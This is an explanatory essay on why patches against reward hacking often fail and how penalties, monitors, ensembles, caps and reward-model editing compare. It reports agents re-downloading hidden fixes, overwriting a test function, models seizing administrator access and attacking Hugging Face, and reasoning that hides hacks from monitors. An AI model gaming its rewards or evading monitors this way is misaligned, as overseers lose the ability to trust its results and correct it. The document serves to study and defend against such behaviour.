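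By the same argument, the ratio of the kth-largest error to the next exceeds r with probability r^(−kα), so neighbouring errors get closer in size further down the list. For α = 1, typical sizes fall roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The table compares ten errors of those sizes with two extreme cases. One has a single error of 82 and nine errors of 2, as in the earlier example of a sum of 100, and the other has ten equal errors.

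| Errors removed, largest first | One extreme error | Sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 … 1/10 | Ten equal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% remains | 100% remains | 100% remains |
| 1 | 18% | 66% | 90% |
| 2 | 16% | 49% | 80% |
| 5 | 10% | 22% | 50% |

Removing one of n equal errors removes 1/n of the total. For errors drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, the single-big-jump principle predicts the pattern with one extreme error when the total is far above its average. Ordinary totals from the same distribution look more like the middle column, where the first patch helps most but leaves two-thirds of the error.

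These figures apply to rescoring old submissions, but an agent that continues training can switch to another exploit. If it always uses the best one available, a patch reduces its gain only from the largest error to the second-largest. With α = 1, this reduces the gain by less than 50% half the time. On a pass-or-fail task, every working exploit earns the same reward, so a patch may have no lasting effect if a second exploit is easy to find.

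### Patching coding environments

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes two successive patches that the Qwen Team tried while training a coding agent on tasks based on bugs that programmers had already fixed on GitHub. To hide the fixes, the team first removed each project's links to its online copy, along with the branches and tags that could lead to later versions. Later in training, agents began trying to reconnect to GitHub or download the project's history with other tools.

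The team didn't want to block the internet completely, because agents need it to install software and read documentation. Its second patch instead blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a keyword for network access, such as "curl" or "git". The agent also received a message that the action was prohibited. The team then inspected runs by hand and reported that the patch had effectively eliminated the hacking.

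If we group hacks by the patch that stops them, the later workarounds were one exploit with several routes, because one rule blocked them all. The first patch had closed some routes to the fixes, but the model could still get copies of them online. The report doesn't give hack rates before and after each patch, so we can't tell what share of the error either patch removed.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* says that Xiaomi adopted the official SWE-bench method for hiding later changes and then repeatedly confirmed that its model showed no reward hacking. One patch may have been enough, but the model may also have had fewer ways to reach the internet, or the checks may have missed other commands.

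In *Maco-RL* (2026), agents found copies of the solution in three places. One agent retrieved a fix from the project's history, another copied the missing code from a folder of build files, and a third recovered it from a second source folder and repaired the import errors. The researchers had to delete each kind of copy separately, so they count as three exploits under the repair test. A more general repair, such as checking the whole environment for copies before training, could cover all three.

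An agent's next exploit is sometimes much more harmful than the one its developers patched. Rogero describes OpenAI models that exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI revoked that access, patched the vulnerabilities and continued training. Within days the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. Rogero concludes that developers usually can't prevent every form of cheating.

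### Patching the scorer or penalising the model

A developer who detects a hack can fix the scoring code so that the hack no longer works, or leave the code alone and penalise the model for hacking. METR recommends fixing the code. A successful fix removes the reward for the hack whether or not a monitor detects it. A penalty applies only when the monitor detects the hack, so training favours hacks that go undetected.

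*Steering RL Training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a controlled comparison in which researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to solve programming problems. The instructions mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check each solution, but not that the model could write its own version, which would replace the real one. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of its answers. In every run, it learned to replace the function within about 80 to 100 steps. After training, 79 per cent of its answers were hacks, and another 14 per cent were correct but also replaced the tests.

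The model replaced the test function in at least six ways. Some replacements returned immediately, some checked only the easy examples, and some printed the results without checking them. One patch would stop all of these, because each depends on replacing the function. When the researchers trained the model without the loophole, it almost never hacked, even when they later tested it with the loophole open.

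The researchers also left the loophole open and tried two ways of handling answers that a monitor flagged. One was a penalty equal to the points a correct solution earned. The other, screening, removed flagged answers from the training step so that they had no direct effect on the model. With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept hacking at about zero and screening kept it at 0.9 per cent. Both also produced models that solved more problems than the one trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Patching the loophole is therefore not always better for performance, although few developers have a perfect monitor.

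With imperfect monitors, most training runs ended with either almost no hacking or hacking in 40 to 60 per cent of answers. With a penalty and a monitor that was right 90 per cent of the time, hacking averaged 15 per cent over three runs, but it had taken hold in only one of them. If the other two had almost none, the rate in that run was about 45 per cent. These differences between runs suggest that one exploit either spreads or doesn't, and that a single training run is a poor test of a fix.

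We can work out how large a penalty needs to be. Suppose a hack earns R points, the penalty is p, and the monitor catches a fraction c of hacks but also wrongly flags a fraction f of failed honest attempts. A hack then earns R − cp on average and a failed attempt earns −fp. The hack is worse than failing only if

p > R / (c − f).

If the monitor is right 90 per cent of the time on both hacks and honest answers, the penalty p must be more than 1.25 times the reward R for hacks to earn less on average than honest failures. If it is right 70 per cent of the time, p must be more than 2.5R. The researchers set p equal to R, so hacks that sometimes escaped the monitor could still earn more than honest failures. On problems the model rarely solves, this is enough for training to reinforce the hack. The post attributes one of the failed runs to an insufficient penalty.

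Overall accuracy was not the best guide to whether a monitor would work. Penalties based on a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, reduced hacking to zero even though the probe was right only 80 per cent of the time during training. An AI judge with an accuracy of about 50 per cent also gave some protection when combined with a penalty, because it caught roughly 85 to 95 per cent of hacks. However, its many false alarms meant the model learned less about programming. Screening with the same judge failed in two of three runs.

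In the runs where hacking took hold, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training. The researchers saw signs that the model had learned to produce hacks the monitors missed, but they had too few runs to be sure.

Another approach, inoculation prompting, encourages hacking in the training instructions and removes that encouragement when the model is tested. It is meant to teach the model to hack only when told to. The results varied widely between runs, and the instructions that protected best against hacking also reduced programming performance the most.

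### When training changes only the explanation

Training can also make hacking less visible without making it less common. Google found this in a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
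| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61 per cent fall describes how often the model used certain hacking-related terms, not how often it openly hacked. Someone who counted only those terms would have concluded that the model was hacking less. If hacks rose by the same 26 per cent as the suspicious features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning then fell only from 89 to 80, while the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

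In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible during training, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the fall in mentions in the first run. That run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect might be larger or smaller elsewhere.

Patches don't avoid this problem completely, because developers can patch only the hacks they find. An exploit that never appears in the model's reasoning may stay unpatched longer. But a model gains nothing by hiding an exploit that no longer works.

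According to *why do models task game*, whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends partly on what it believes about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. A fix that works under close supervision may therefore need a separate test under looser supervision.

### Combining and capping ratings

When a reward model's bias is diffuse, developers have no single loophole to patch. They can draw fewer answers in best-of-N selection, which optimizes less strongly against the reward model but doesn't remove its biases. They can also combine several reward models, limit their ratings or edit the models.

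An ensemble averages the ratings of several reward models so that their separate errors partly cancel. If each model's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of an average of k models has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Averaging five reward models with uncorrelated errors reduces the standard deviation of the error to 45 per cent of its original value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 77 per cent, and adding more models can't bring it below 71 per cent. Reward models trained on the same human comparisons may all have learned to prefer long answers, and averaging can't remove a bias they share. *Helping or herding?*, which Liu and colleagues cite, concludes that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

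Averaging is also a weak defence against a single extreme error. If one of five models overrates an answer by 100 points and the others rate it correctly, the average is 20 points too high. Taking the median rating would remove the error. Taking the lowest rating would stop this exploit too, but would reject good answers that any one model underrates.

Capping does the opposite, limiting extreme errors and leaving small ones unchanged. Kwa and colleagues explain that the cap has to apply to each answer's reward, not just to the average. If only the average is capped, a few answers with enormous errors can bring it close to the maximum while the rest of the model's behaviour hardly changes. Once the average is near the cap, the penalty for drift favours staying close to the starting behaviour, so true performance barely improves.

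A cap can itself cause harm if true performance also has extreme values. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, where rare large gains and losses matter a lot. Suppose a cautious strategy earns £1 every day, while a risky one earns £2 on 99 days out of 100 and loses £300 on the remaining day. The risky strategy loses an average of £1.02 a day. If the developer limits each day's reward to between −5 and 5, the risky strategy appears to gain an average of £1.93 a day and beats the cautious one.

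Caps also don't stop exploits that collect many ordinary rewards. Researchers who train agents on Atari games often limit each change in score to between −1 and 1. The same rule in CoastRunners would have reduced the value of each target, but the boat could still have gained reward by circling the lagoon.

### Editing the reward model

*HARVE* is a method for removing several biases from a reward model without retraining it. Many reward models turn an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and then calculate the rating as a weighted sum, w · h. Liu and colleagues change only the weights, w.

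- They collect pairs in which the reward model prefers the hacked answer to the good one.
- For each type of flaw, they average the difference between the two lists of numbers. This gives a direction v, which they scale to length 1.
- They subtract from w the part that points along these directions, multiplied by a chosen strength α. (This α has nothing to do with the tail index.)

With a single direction v, the new weights are w − α(w · v)v. For example, if w is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), moving an answer one unit along v originally adds 3 points to its rating. With α = 1, the new weights are (0, 4), and the same move adds nothing. With α = 1.25, the new weights are (−0.75, 4), and the move lowers the rating. Liu and colleagues used strengths between 1.1 and 2.5.

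For each of eight reward models, they chose the three or four kinds of flaw in legal and professional answers on which it did worst. After the edit, the models preferred the good answer more often on new examples of these flaws. The improvement ranged from 15 to 36 percentage points, and it was larger than the improvement from retraining in every case. (The paper gives an average gain of 21.1 points, but the results in its main table average 24.0.)

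The edit had smaller effects on the flaws it didn't target. Performance on them improved for five of the eight models and fell by up to 1.9 points for the other three. Seven of the eight also improved on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models. But the researchers used RM-Bench results to choose the strength of each edit, so this is not a fully independent check.

These results suggest a pattern between one dominant error and many tiny ones, since changing only three or four directions repaired much of the damage. Liu and colleagues also tried to separate each direction into general writing style and everything else. Removing only the style part made performance 0.8 points worse on average, while removing only the rest improved it by 5.3 points. Removing the full directions improved it by 16.7 points, so most of the gain can't be explained by adding the two separate effects.

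The method requires examples of the flaws that developers want to remove and access to the reward model's internal numbers. Liu and colleagues tested the edited reward models only by having them compare finished answers. They did not train a chat model against the edited reward models, and a chat model trained that way could still learn to exploit a bias that the edit left in place.
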